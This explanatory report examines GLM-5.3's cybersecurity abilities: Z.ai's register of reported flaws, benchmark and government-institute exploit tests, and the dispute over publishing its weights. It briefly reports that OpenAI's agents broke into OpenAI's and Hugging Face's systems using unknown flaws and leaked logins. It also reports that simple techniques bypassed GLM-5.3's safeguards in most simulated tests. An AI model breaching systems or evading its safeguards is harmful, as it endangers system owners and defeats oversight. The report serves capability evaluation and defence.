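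Severity grades can change after a maintainer examines a flaw. Anthropic's register can record up to three grades for each flaw, one each from the model, an outside security firm and the maintainer, and these may differ.

Z.ai also reports that the oldest flaw dates from 1981 and that the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. Much of the register must therefore concern very old code. These flaws may have been hard to find, or nobody may have examined the code for decades.

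### Why 2,383 entries were secret

Only 53 of the entries were public on 18 August. Z.ai withheld the details of the other 2,383 under coordinated disclosure, the usual way of handling newly found flaws.

Suppose someone discovers that the photo viewer from the earlier example doesn't check an image's dimensions. If they publish this immediately, attackers learn about it while every copy of the viewer is still vulnerable. So they tell the maintainers privately and keep quiet until the maintainers release a fix. The two sides usually work to a deadline, often 90 days, so the maintainers can't put off the fix forever.

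A register that is 98% secret is therefore normal for a company that has just reported a large batch of flaws. But it also means that outsiders can't check most of the entries. (The register has 53 public entries and 53 low-severity ones, but this is a coincidence. All six entries on its front page are public, and their grades are high or medium.)

Those six are in the Linux kernel, Apple's WebKit browser engine, the FreeBSD operating system, the media software GStreamer, the network monitor Suricata and the website manager Joomla. Anyone can look up each flaw by its CVE number, the international identifier for a publicly recorded flaw.

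*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* describes all 2,436 flaws as "verified" and reports that Z.ai submitted them to CNVD and CNNVD, China's national vulnerability databases. The register has no count of flaws that maintainers have confirmed or fixed, so 2,436 is best read as the number of flaws that Z.ai and its partners have reported.

Maintainers may need a long time to work through them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) writes as a coordinator of vulnerability reports for large open-source projects. His projects keep a flaw secret for at most 90 days, but in April he described their processes as "bursting at the seams" because of the many new reports. For each one, somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and prepare a fix. Another participant in the same discussion asked finders who publish a flaw to at least supply a possible patch. The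 number of public entries in a register therefore depends on how busy the maintainers are as well as the quality of the reports.

### Who found them

The register also records who submitted each flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the totals for the four largest contributors as of 18 August:

| Submitter | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clouditera Security | 1,364 | 56% |
| NASP laboratory, Tsinghua University | 325 | 13% |
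| AOSP laboratory, Nankai University | 212 | 9% |
| NSFOCUS, a security company | 205 | 8% |

That leaves 330 entries, or 14%, for everyone else, including Z.ai's own staff. noze concludes that the figures describe a disclosure programme rather than a model.

The contributors also didn't all use GLM-5.3. Axios and Antipov both credit GLM models in general. 爱范儿's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Z.ai began systematic work on AI for cybersecurity in September 2025, almost a year before it announced GLM-5.3. The public FreeBSD entry has a CNNVD number from May 2026, before Z.ai had released even GLM-5.2, so if a model helped find this flaw, it was almost certainly an older one.

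The contributors' own tools matter too, and NSFOCUS's results on CyberGym suggest they matter a lot. NSFOCUS has built a system that turns the working methods of its human attack specialists into procedures for a model to follow. The system scored 93.63% on CyberGym with GLM-5.2 and 95.02% with GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 77.2% and 84.5% for the two models without NSFOCUS's system. GLM-5.2 in that system therefore beat GLM-5.3 in Claude Code by about nine points. Switching to GLM-5.3 raised NSFOCUS's score by only 1.4 points, but the score was already close to the benchmark's estimated ceiling.

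If the same is true of searches of real software, the number of flaws a contributor found could have depended more on its system than on which GLM model it used. The register has no comparison that would separate the two effects.

One later find is unusually well confirmed. In October, 爱范儿 reported that Microsoft had credited "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai" in its security acknowledgements, where it names researchers only after it has confirmed the flaw and agreed on how to handle it. The credit shows that a GLM model can help find a real flaw in a major commercial product.

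This case also shows how hard it is to separate the model's contribution from a person's. Microsoft has ranked Chen its top security researcher of the year five times, and he joined Z.ai around the time of the credit. He was previously chief technology officer of CyberKunlun, one of the firms that worked with Z.ai on its field tests. He might have found the flaw without GLM, though perhaps more slowly. Microsoft's credit also omits the version of GLM.

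### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's own searches

Anthropic has published larger counts of flaws than Z.ai. By June 2026, members of Project Glasswing had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Antipov. The comparable number in Z.ai's register is 1,097, not 2,436, so the Glasswing total was at least nine times as large.

The gap is weak evidence about the two models that Z.ai compared on CyberGym. Glasswing's members include Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and many of them could use large security teams to search their own private code. Their total also dates from about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5, so they must have found most of the flaws with its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

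A second set of results, from Anthropic's own searches of open-source software, is closer in kind to Z.ai's register. Anthropic (2026) publishes how many flaws have reached each stage between a model's first suspicion and a repair. These were the totals on 2 November, covering a year of searches with several Claude models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
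| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic says this human review is the slowest step. To avoid the delay, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, and it warns that some may be false alarms.

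Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than the firms' verdicts, which also count duplicates and flaws that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Patches take time, so the 12% will probably rise. An acknowledgement is weaker evidence, because it means only that the maintainer has responded to the report, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

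Anthropic also makes its secret entries partly checkable by publishing a hash for each one, a string of characters calculated from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but changing them would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the original hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the details since the hash was published, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real.

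Even public entries can be hard to interpret. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined an earlier version of Anthropic's register and found signs that maintainers had already fixed some flaws independently. It compared these cases to a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and repaired well before Anthropic reported it. Many teams now search the same popular programs with similar tools, so adding up their registers would count some flaws twice.

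Z.ai's partners and Anthropic searched some of the same software, but there is less sign that they found the same flaws. Four of the six projects on the front page of Z.ai's register (Linux, FreeBSD, Suricata and Joomla) also appear in Anthropic's list of public CVE records, though none of the six CVE numbers does. In these four projects, each search therefore found at least one flaw that is missing from the other's public list.

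### From 759 crashes to nine new flaws

CyberGym's creators found far fewer flaws in a search they ran in 2025. They started with 759 AI-generated inputs that had crashed the patched versions of programs in 60 projects, which can be a sign of unreported flaws. Only 35 of the inputs still crashed the latest versions. Manual review narrowed those to nine separate new flaws.

noze works this out as about 84 crashes for every new flaw and advises security teams to plan their staffing around that ratio. This is too pessimistic for a team that searches current software. The benchmark uses old versions of programs, and 724 of the 759 inputs no longer crashed the latest ones, mostly because developers had changed or repaired the code in the meantime. A computer can discard those inputs automatically. People had to examine only the remaining 35, or about four for each new flaw, and some of the 35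 were probably duplicates.

The models of 2025 were also much weaker than GLM-5.3 or Mythos 5. Still, the search shows how much a count depends on the stage at which it is taken. The same work produced 759 crashes, 35 crashes in current software or nine new flaws, depending on the stage. Anthropic's total for 2 November could likewise be given as 37,966 flaws or 629. Z.ai has published one total, 2,436, and its register doesn't show how many candidates its partners rejected to reach it.

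### One minor flaw in curl

Results can depend as much on the software being tested as on the model. Mythos Preview, which found most of Glasswing's 10,000 flaws, reported only five in curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. The curl project reviewed the five and confirmed one as a minor vulnerability. Three were false alarms, and the other was a bug that didn't affect security.

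Curl's developers and outside researchers had already searched its code for years, with fuzzers and more recently with other AI tools, so there was probably much less left to find than in an old program that few people had examined. If another model had reported 20 real flaws in a neglected project, that would not show it was better than Mythos Preview.

False alarms also depend on the target. Only one of the five curl reports described a real vulnerability, compared with 94.2% of the Claude findings that Anthropic's outside firms reviewed. Five reports are a very small sample, but if each had a 94.2% chance of being real, the chance of getting no more than one would be about 1 in 19,000, so the two rates must reflect different conditions. In well-searched code, a larger share of what still looks suspicious is likely to be harmless. The judges also differed, since curl's own maintainers judged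 the curl reports, while firms engaged by Anthropic judged the Claude findings.

### What field counts add to the benchmarks

A confirmed new flaw is evidence of the ability to find a flaw without being told that the program has one, which Level 1 of CyberGym doesn't test. The model also couldn't have recalled a report of the flaw, because there was none, although familiarity with the code could still help. Searches of real software also cover more kinds of flaw. The public Joomla entry is a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser, and the Suricata flaw lets email attachments avoid detection. CyberGym could not score either, because it counts only crashes caused by memory errors.

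The 2,436 total is much less useful for ranking models, partly because it's unknown how many of the entries are real. If they were confirmed at the same rate as the Claude findings reviewed for Anthropic, about 2,290 would be real, compared with about 490 at the rate for the curl reports. The higher number is more plausible, because professional security teams submitted most of the entries and had reason to check them first. That checking is human work, and the register doesn't record how much of it each entry took.

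Z.ai hasn't published the cost of the searches either. Finding 2,436 flaws in a week on a small budget would be far more impressive than finding them over eleven months with several laboratories and companies working on it. The second is probably closer to what happened, since Z.ai's security research began in September 2025.

Results from GLM-5.3 alone may become easier to collect. Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan codebases for vulnerabilities, alongside the model, according to WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also plans to audit selected open-source projects. A record of every scan, including those that found nothing, would show how often the model raises false alarms and how much its results vary between programs.

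## Tests by government institutes and by Anthropic

Before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, American and British government institutes tested GLM-5.2 and estimated that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models in security work. The American institute CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found that it was much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Their results broadly agree with the ExploitBench scores in Z.ai's table, where GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5, but are much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead on CyberGym.

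### Where GLM-5.2 stood in July

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released it. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. To make sure that its set-up wasn't reducing the model's performance, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. It tested versions of the American models without the filters that screen the public's requests, but any refusals the developers had trained into the models remained.

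According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was about as good at security work as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The newest evidence came from ExploitBench and from CTF-Archive, a collection of hard capture-the-flag puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
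| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles but was 16.5 points behind on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 came last on both.

CAISI combined such results using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. On the resulting scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one would succeed about 91% of the time. The scale also draws on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, but not on CyberGym.

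In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

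The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. Each model had five attempts per task. The tasks cover several skills, including finding and exploiting flaws. A data analyst might manage the easiest ones, while the eight hardest call for at least ten years' experience in security.

The upper end comes from attacks on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The stall is also hard to interpret, since the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

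GLM-5.2 was cheaper than the models it matched. A full-length run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developers' list prices. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore give GLM-5.2 about twice as many attempts, which would partly make up for its lower reliability.

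AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, did not repeat it. CAISI and AISI tested the model together and published their results a week later. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't build a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average.

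The gap was also wide on The Last Ones. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders, and the test doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.

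### CAISI's result for GLM-5.3

In CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, GLM-5.3 completed an average of about 9.8 of ExploitBench's 16 steps, or 61%, according to 日本時事新聞. Z.ai had claimed 8.7 steps, or 54.4%. The higher score from an outside tester is good evidence that Z.ai hadn't exaggerated its own.

The harness is a more likely cause of the difference than the scoring rule. Z.ai used Claude Code, whereas in July CAISI's version of ExploitBench prompted models to continue when they stopped early. CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and counted the best, while Z.ai credited every step the model reached in any of three runs. Z.ai's rule is slightly more lenient because it can combine steps from different runs, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference.

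The 61% is also higher than the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, but this doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 had overtaken that model. The best of three attempts will usually beat the average attempt, and the July score may be an average. For example, a model that reaches a step in half of its runs has an 88% chance of reaching it at least once in three runs.

Anthropic's 78.0% for Mythos 5 is a better comparison because it also credits steps from any of three runs. GLM-5.3 still trails that score by about 17 points in CAISI's result, compared with 23.6 points in Z.ai's own table.

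Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Mythos 5 isn't an open-weight model, so the ranking doesn't help establish whether GLM-5.3 beat it.

### Japan's failed first run

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 2 October, after comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the same way, generally with one attempt per flaw and a limit of 300 turns. At first, GLM-5.3 appeared to do worse than its predecessor, averaging 0.61 of the 16 steps compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

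The run records showed that on 32 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that scores exploits, so it would have received no credit even if it had written working code. The records contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its exchanges with the harness.

The institute changed three settings so that the harness explicitly switched on the model's reasoning mode, kept the reasoning it received, and sent earlier reasoning back to the model with each new input. These settings can matter a great deal in a long task, because without them the model may have to continue without its earlier reasoning.

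With the new settings, GLM-5.3 called the scoring tool 181 times, up from 19, and no flaw went unscored. Its average rose almost fourteenfold, to 8.34 steps. GLM-5.2's rose by only a fifth. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it couldn't say how much each had contributed. 日本時事新聞 gives these results:

| | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, out of 16 | 8.34 | 5.22 | 3.37 |
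| Flaws on which it reached at least the third-highest of five grades | 31 | 19 | 5 |
| Flaws on which it reached the highest grade | 8 | 1 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choice for seven of the eight flaws in the highest grade. For the eighth, it gained control of which instruction the program would execute next. GLM-5.3 could therefore complete exploits in V8, which was unclear from Z.ai's average score.

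GLM-5.3 still completed them less often than Mythos 5. It succeeded on 7 of 41 flaws, or 17%, compared with 32% of Mythos 5's runs in Anthropic's tests. The harnesses differed, and with only 41 attempts GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%. But 17% is between the rates Anthropic measured for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and GLM-5.3's average score is also between theirs.

The table probably overstates GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8. Its score of 5.22 for Opus 4.8 is the one the institute reported on 2 October, before it revised the settings. That score equals 32.6%, while CAISI measured 38.1% for the same model and Anthropic measured 40.0%. Using CAISI's figure would shrink GLM-5.3's lead from 3.1 steps to 2.2.

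Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or roughly $85 for each flaw on which it reached the highest grade. On the 40 flaws where a comparison was possible, it used an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach even the lowest grade, more than either of the other models. Because its tokens were cheaper, this still came to $3.70 per flaw, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

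The institute cautioned that it had tested only V8, not a complete browser. A browser has further defences, including a separate sandbox around the process that runs V8, so taking control of V8 doesn't mean taking control of someone's computer. The scores also can't rule out recall. Finding out which weakness each exploit used would require examining the submitted code and the record of the run.

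The failed first run also shows how easily a tester can underestimate an open-weight model. Users can change the harness, tools and instructions, so the institute warned that a low score under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

The institute proposed using the results to help decide which flaws to repair first. Security teams already rank flaws by severity, evidence of real attacks and the estimated chance of an attack soon. They would also consider what a particular AI model has managed to do with a flaw, once someone has confirmed which weakness the model used. A team would then check whether it runs the affected version of the software and whether outsiders can reach that software. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

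### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

In the study Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and describe both as strong at building complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026) summarises the result as a near-match in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

Mythos Preview is older than Mythos 5, the model in Z.ai's CyberGym comparison. According to the security vendor Penligent, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April and later presented Mythos 5 as an improved version, with gains in cybersecurity, biology and healthcare. Anthropic's scores for the two models are almost equal on CyberGym but differ by nine points on ExploitBench. By the time of the study, Anthropic had also launched Mythos 5.1, so GLM-5.3 was approaching the performance of a model that Anthropic had already replaced twice.

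Abdullahi's headline is easy to confuse with Baptista and Chen's August report that GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities. Neither supports the claim that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos 5 at building exploits.

A model can also be "near" another and still be clearly behind it. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3's success rate within two hours was about 70% of Mythos Preview's. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is 14.6 points below Anthropic's for Mythos Preview. With CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3, the gap would be about eight points.

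Anthropic has an interest in how people see GLM-5.3 because it sells competing models and restricts its strongest security models to vetted partners, arguing that wide access is dangerous. Evidence that a rival has published a powerful model without adequate protection strengthens that argument. But Anthropic gains little commercially by reporting that a cheaper Chinese model nearly matches one it judged in April to be too risky for general release.

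Tests by organizations other than Anthropic also support the finding on capability. CAISI and Japan's institute, neither of which sells AI models, both measured a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. In Irregular's simulated attacks, described by Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 achieved the firm's best result for an open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They add that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

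### How many months behind

Epoch AI has estimated how far GLM-5.3 lags behind the best closed models using its Cyber-ECI, the index that combines many security benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on the index and matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The estimated lag of six to seven months seems at first to conflict with Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a near-match between the two would suggest a lag not much longer than four months. The estimate also seems inconsistent with those from July. It puts GLM-5.3 roughly level with models from February, but CAISI and AISI matched GLM-5.2 with a February model on some or all of their tests, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as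 high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

The jump in April may explain much of this. Suppose the best closed model scores 30 on some index in February, and the next one scores 60 in April. An open-weight model that scores 31 in August has passed only the February model, so it is about six months behind. An open-weight model that scores 59 in August is also counted as about six months behind, although it has nearly caught up with the April model. A large improvement can therefore leave the lag unchanged if it falls just short of the next closed model's score.

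The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. AISI's own results for GLM-5.2 ranged from four months behind on short tasks to almost seven on simulated networks, so Barry's figure of six to seven months doesn't show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since July.

All these estimates are also based on the dates when developers announced or released their models. A company may use a stronger model internally before announcing it, and then the lag behind the best existing model is longer than the published estimate.

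### The results beside Z.ai's table

| Tester | Date in 2026 | Model and test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 8 July | GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 21.4% | Opus 4.8: 38.1%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months behind | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 |
| UK AISI / CAISI | 23 July | Kimi K3, ExploitBench | 32%, no complete exploits | GLM-5.2: 24% |
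| CAISI | 17 September | GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | About 61%, best of three attempts | Most capable open-weight model |
| Anthropic | 29 September | GLM-5.3, building exploits | Near-match | Mythos Preview |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | 52.1%, highest grade on 8 of 41 flaws | Opus 4.8: 32.6%; GLM-5.2: 21.0% |

The institutes' ExploitBench results agree well with Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which is between Japan's 52.1% and CAISI's 61%. It reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2, close to the institutes' 21% to 24%. The models also rank in the same order wherever the tests overlap, with GLM-5.3 ahead of Opus 4.8, which is ahead of GLM-5.2.

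Z.ai reported a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, which almost exactly matches the result of the joint test by CAISI and AISI. This may not be independent confirmation, because CAISI and AISI had published their result three weeks before Z.ai's announcement and Z.ai could have taken the score from them.

The table has no CyberGym scores, so it can't confirm or refute GLM-5.3's lead of 10 or 11 tasks. The scores do make Z.ai's reporting more credible in general.

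The British results show that a CyberGym score close to Mythos 5's is weak evidence of other security skills. In Z.ai's table, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, half a point below Mythos 5. If AISI tested the same version, that model was only about as good as Opus 4.5 on short security tasks, and on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when Anthropic released it.

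Kimi K3 is a similar case. It scored 80.0% on CyberGym, within four points of Mythos 5, but didn't complete any exploits in the joint test.

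## The delayed release of the weights and the dispute over it

Anthropic can refuse customers access to Mythos 5, monitor the organisations it has approved and withdraw their access. Z.ai gave up this control over GLM-5.3 when it published the weights on 28 August 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model privately, and Z.ai can't recall the copies. The near tie between the two models therefore matters to far more people than it would have if both were restricted.

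GLM-5.3's CyberGym score made little difference to attackers, because they could already download Kimi K3, which scored 80.0%. GLM-5.3's lead over existing open-weight models was much larger at exploitation than on CyberGym. The dispute over the release is therefore mostly about exploitation, where GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5.

### Two weeks of testing

Z.ai said in its 14 August announcement that it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it assessed the model's security risks and strengthened its safeguards. WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* quotes the company acknowledging "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same abilities help both defenders and attackers. Selected security partners would try the model first, in controlled settings. According to KrASIA, Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to partners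 and verified users at first, under a "trusted access" programme.

Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took this delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names several organisations that had already worked with Z.ai on "red-teaming trials", including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The results it reports are the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's register, which are evidence of what GLM models can find in other people's software but not of whether GLM-5.3 refuses to help a criminal.

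People outside Z.ai could use GLM-5.3 while the weights were delayed. WIRED described a limited release to trusted partners on 18 August, but DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still due, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and paid access through Z.ai's API. Both accounts may have been correct when written, because Z.ai had said it would widen access in stages. Selling access was less risky than publishing the weights, because Z.ai could still filter and monitor what customers did.

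Nearly all the flaws in Z.ai's register were still secret on 18 August, ten days before Z.ai published the weights. Two weeks is a short time to repair software, and anyone who downloaded the weights could use the model to search the same programs and might find some of the same flaws before the maintainers had fixed them.

### The release and its licence

The Chinese technology site IT Home reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the release of the weights the previous evening, exactly two weeks after the launch. The German site KIberblick also gives 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the weights by noze, gives 25 August, but noze read the download page on 2 September and may have mistaken the date Z.ai set up the page for the release date.

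Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost without conditions. The GLM-5.3 licence closely follows the MIT text but adds one condition. A company whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model to others as a hosted service. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Li Zixuan of Z.ai told users that they could otherwise run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially.

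The condition affects only a few very large companies, which are the hosts most able to monitor their customers. It does not stop a criminal group from using its own copy of the weights. noze also points out that a review at the licensor's discretion is enough to disqualify the licence as open source under the usual definition, so "open weights" is the more accurate term for GLM-5.3.

Hardware is a more practical barrier. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the model's 753 billion parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes, so 217 GB allows only about 2.3 bits per parameter. That implies heavy compression, which usually makes a model less capable. Few people own a machine that can run even the compressed model well, but a company or an organised criminal group can rent one.

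Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a separate model with 321 billion parameters, under the plain MIT licence. DeepLearning.AI reported its release while the larger model's weights were still due. By 2 September, Flash had been downloaded 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times, according to noze. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads of the larger model in a month. These counts don't show how many people use the models, since one user or automated system may download the same files many times. The 84.5% CyberGym score is for the larger model, and Flash can't be assumed to match it.

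Li said Z.ai had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's security abilities. The model card contains only capability scores and no results from this evaluation, so its readers can't tell what the evaluators tried, how often the model refused or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result. Anthropic later found that simple techniques overcame the safeguards in most of its simulated tests, so the safeguards still had large gaps after those two weeks.

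### Who gets the strongest tools

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos 5. It argued that a few companies should not control advanced defensive tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams need them too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", it wrote in a post that Axios quotes. Z.ai also announced Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. It said it would add code auditing to its programming tool, ZCode. Wagner described the plan as a kind of Project Glasswing that treats openness as an asset.

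The best example in favour of open weights is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Greg Brockman describes in *The Defender's Window* how a group of OpenAI's agents got into OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's, using previously unknown flaws and leaked login details. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 after leading American models refused requests for help. An investigator has to show a model the intruder's code and ask what it does, which a filter can misclassify as preparation for an attack.

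Brockman, OpenAI's president, recommends that security teams get approval before they need it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders a model for incident response and malware analysis. That would have helped with Hugging Face's problem if the company had applied in time and OpenAI had accepted it.

Even approved users can lose access. In June the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later and argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. A hospital or a software project that runs a model on its own computers cannot lose access to it in this way.

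Supporters of restricted access answer that it does not have to exclude small projects. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a way to give maintainers of critical software the best tools for free. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* reports on a similar effort, in which the security company Trail of Bits and open-source maintainers work with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's open letter *collective cyberdefense* asks leading AI companies to provide funding, training and model access, especially to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources. Both sides accept Z.ai's point that small teams need help, but they disagree about whether a provider should choose who gets it.

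Much of Z.ai's argument also supports cheap access more than it supports publishing the weights. A volunteer who maintains a small library is unlikely to have a machine that can run GLM-5.3, and would probably use Z.ai's paid service or have Z.ai scan the code. Z.ai could offer both without letting anyone download the model. Publishing the weights mainly benefits teams with their own hardware, who can examine confidential code without sending it to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* pointed out this advantage for the previous model.

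More scanning won't help much if nobody has time to fix what it finds. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, calls AI tools useful but says maintainers already face a deluge. Brockman similarly does not want AI used on OpenAI's own code simply to produce more findings for people to check. The value of Open Source Shield will depend on whether Z.ai supplies tested fixes with its reports.

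### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added some systems to screen risky requests and others to monitor the model's work. The company wanted these protections to allow legitimate work, such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing.

Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai can enforce screening and monitoring on its own service, but a person who runs a private copy can leave them out and can also change the model itself. Z.ai acknowledged in its launch post that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after the release, according to Axios.

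The "trusted access" programme has the same weakness. Z.ai can reserve functions of its own service for verified users, but it can't verify people who run their own copies of the model. To withhold the most sensitive abilities from them, it would have had to publish a weaker model, and there is little sign that it did. The published version refused none of the tasks in Irregular's simulated attacks.

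The security researcher Joshua Saxe made the case against open weights before GLM-5.3 existed, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that can privately help with many tasks could transform it. On this view, a moderately capable model that criminals can use is more dangerous than a stronger one they can't get. Private use lets companies protect their source code, but it also lets attackers hide their work from anyone who might report it.

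Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, since closed models have caused serious harm too. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and an open-weight model helped with the investigation. But OpenAI could stop its agents and tighten its requirements afterwards, as Brockman says it is doing, while Z.ai can't do that for copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

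### Brockman's warning

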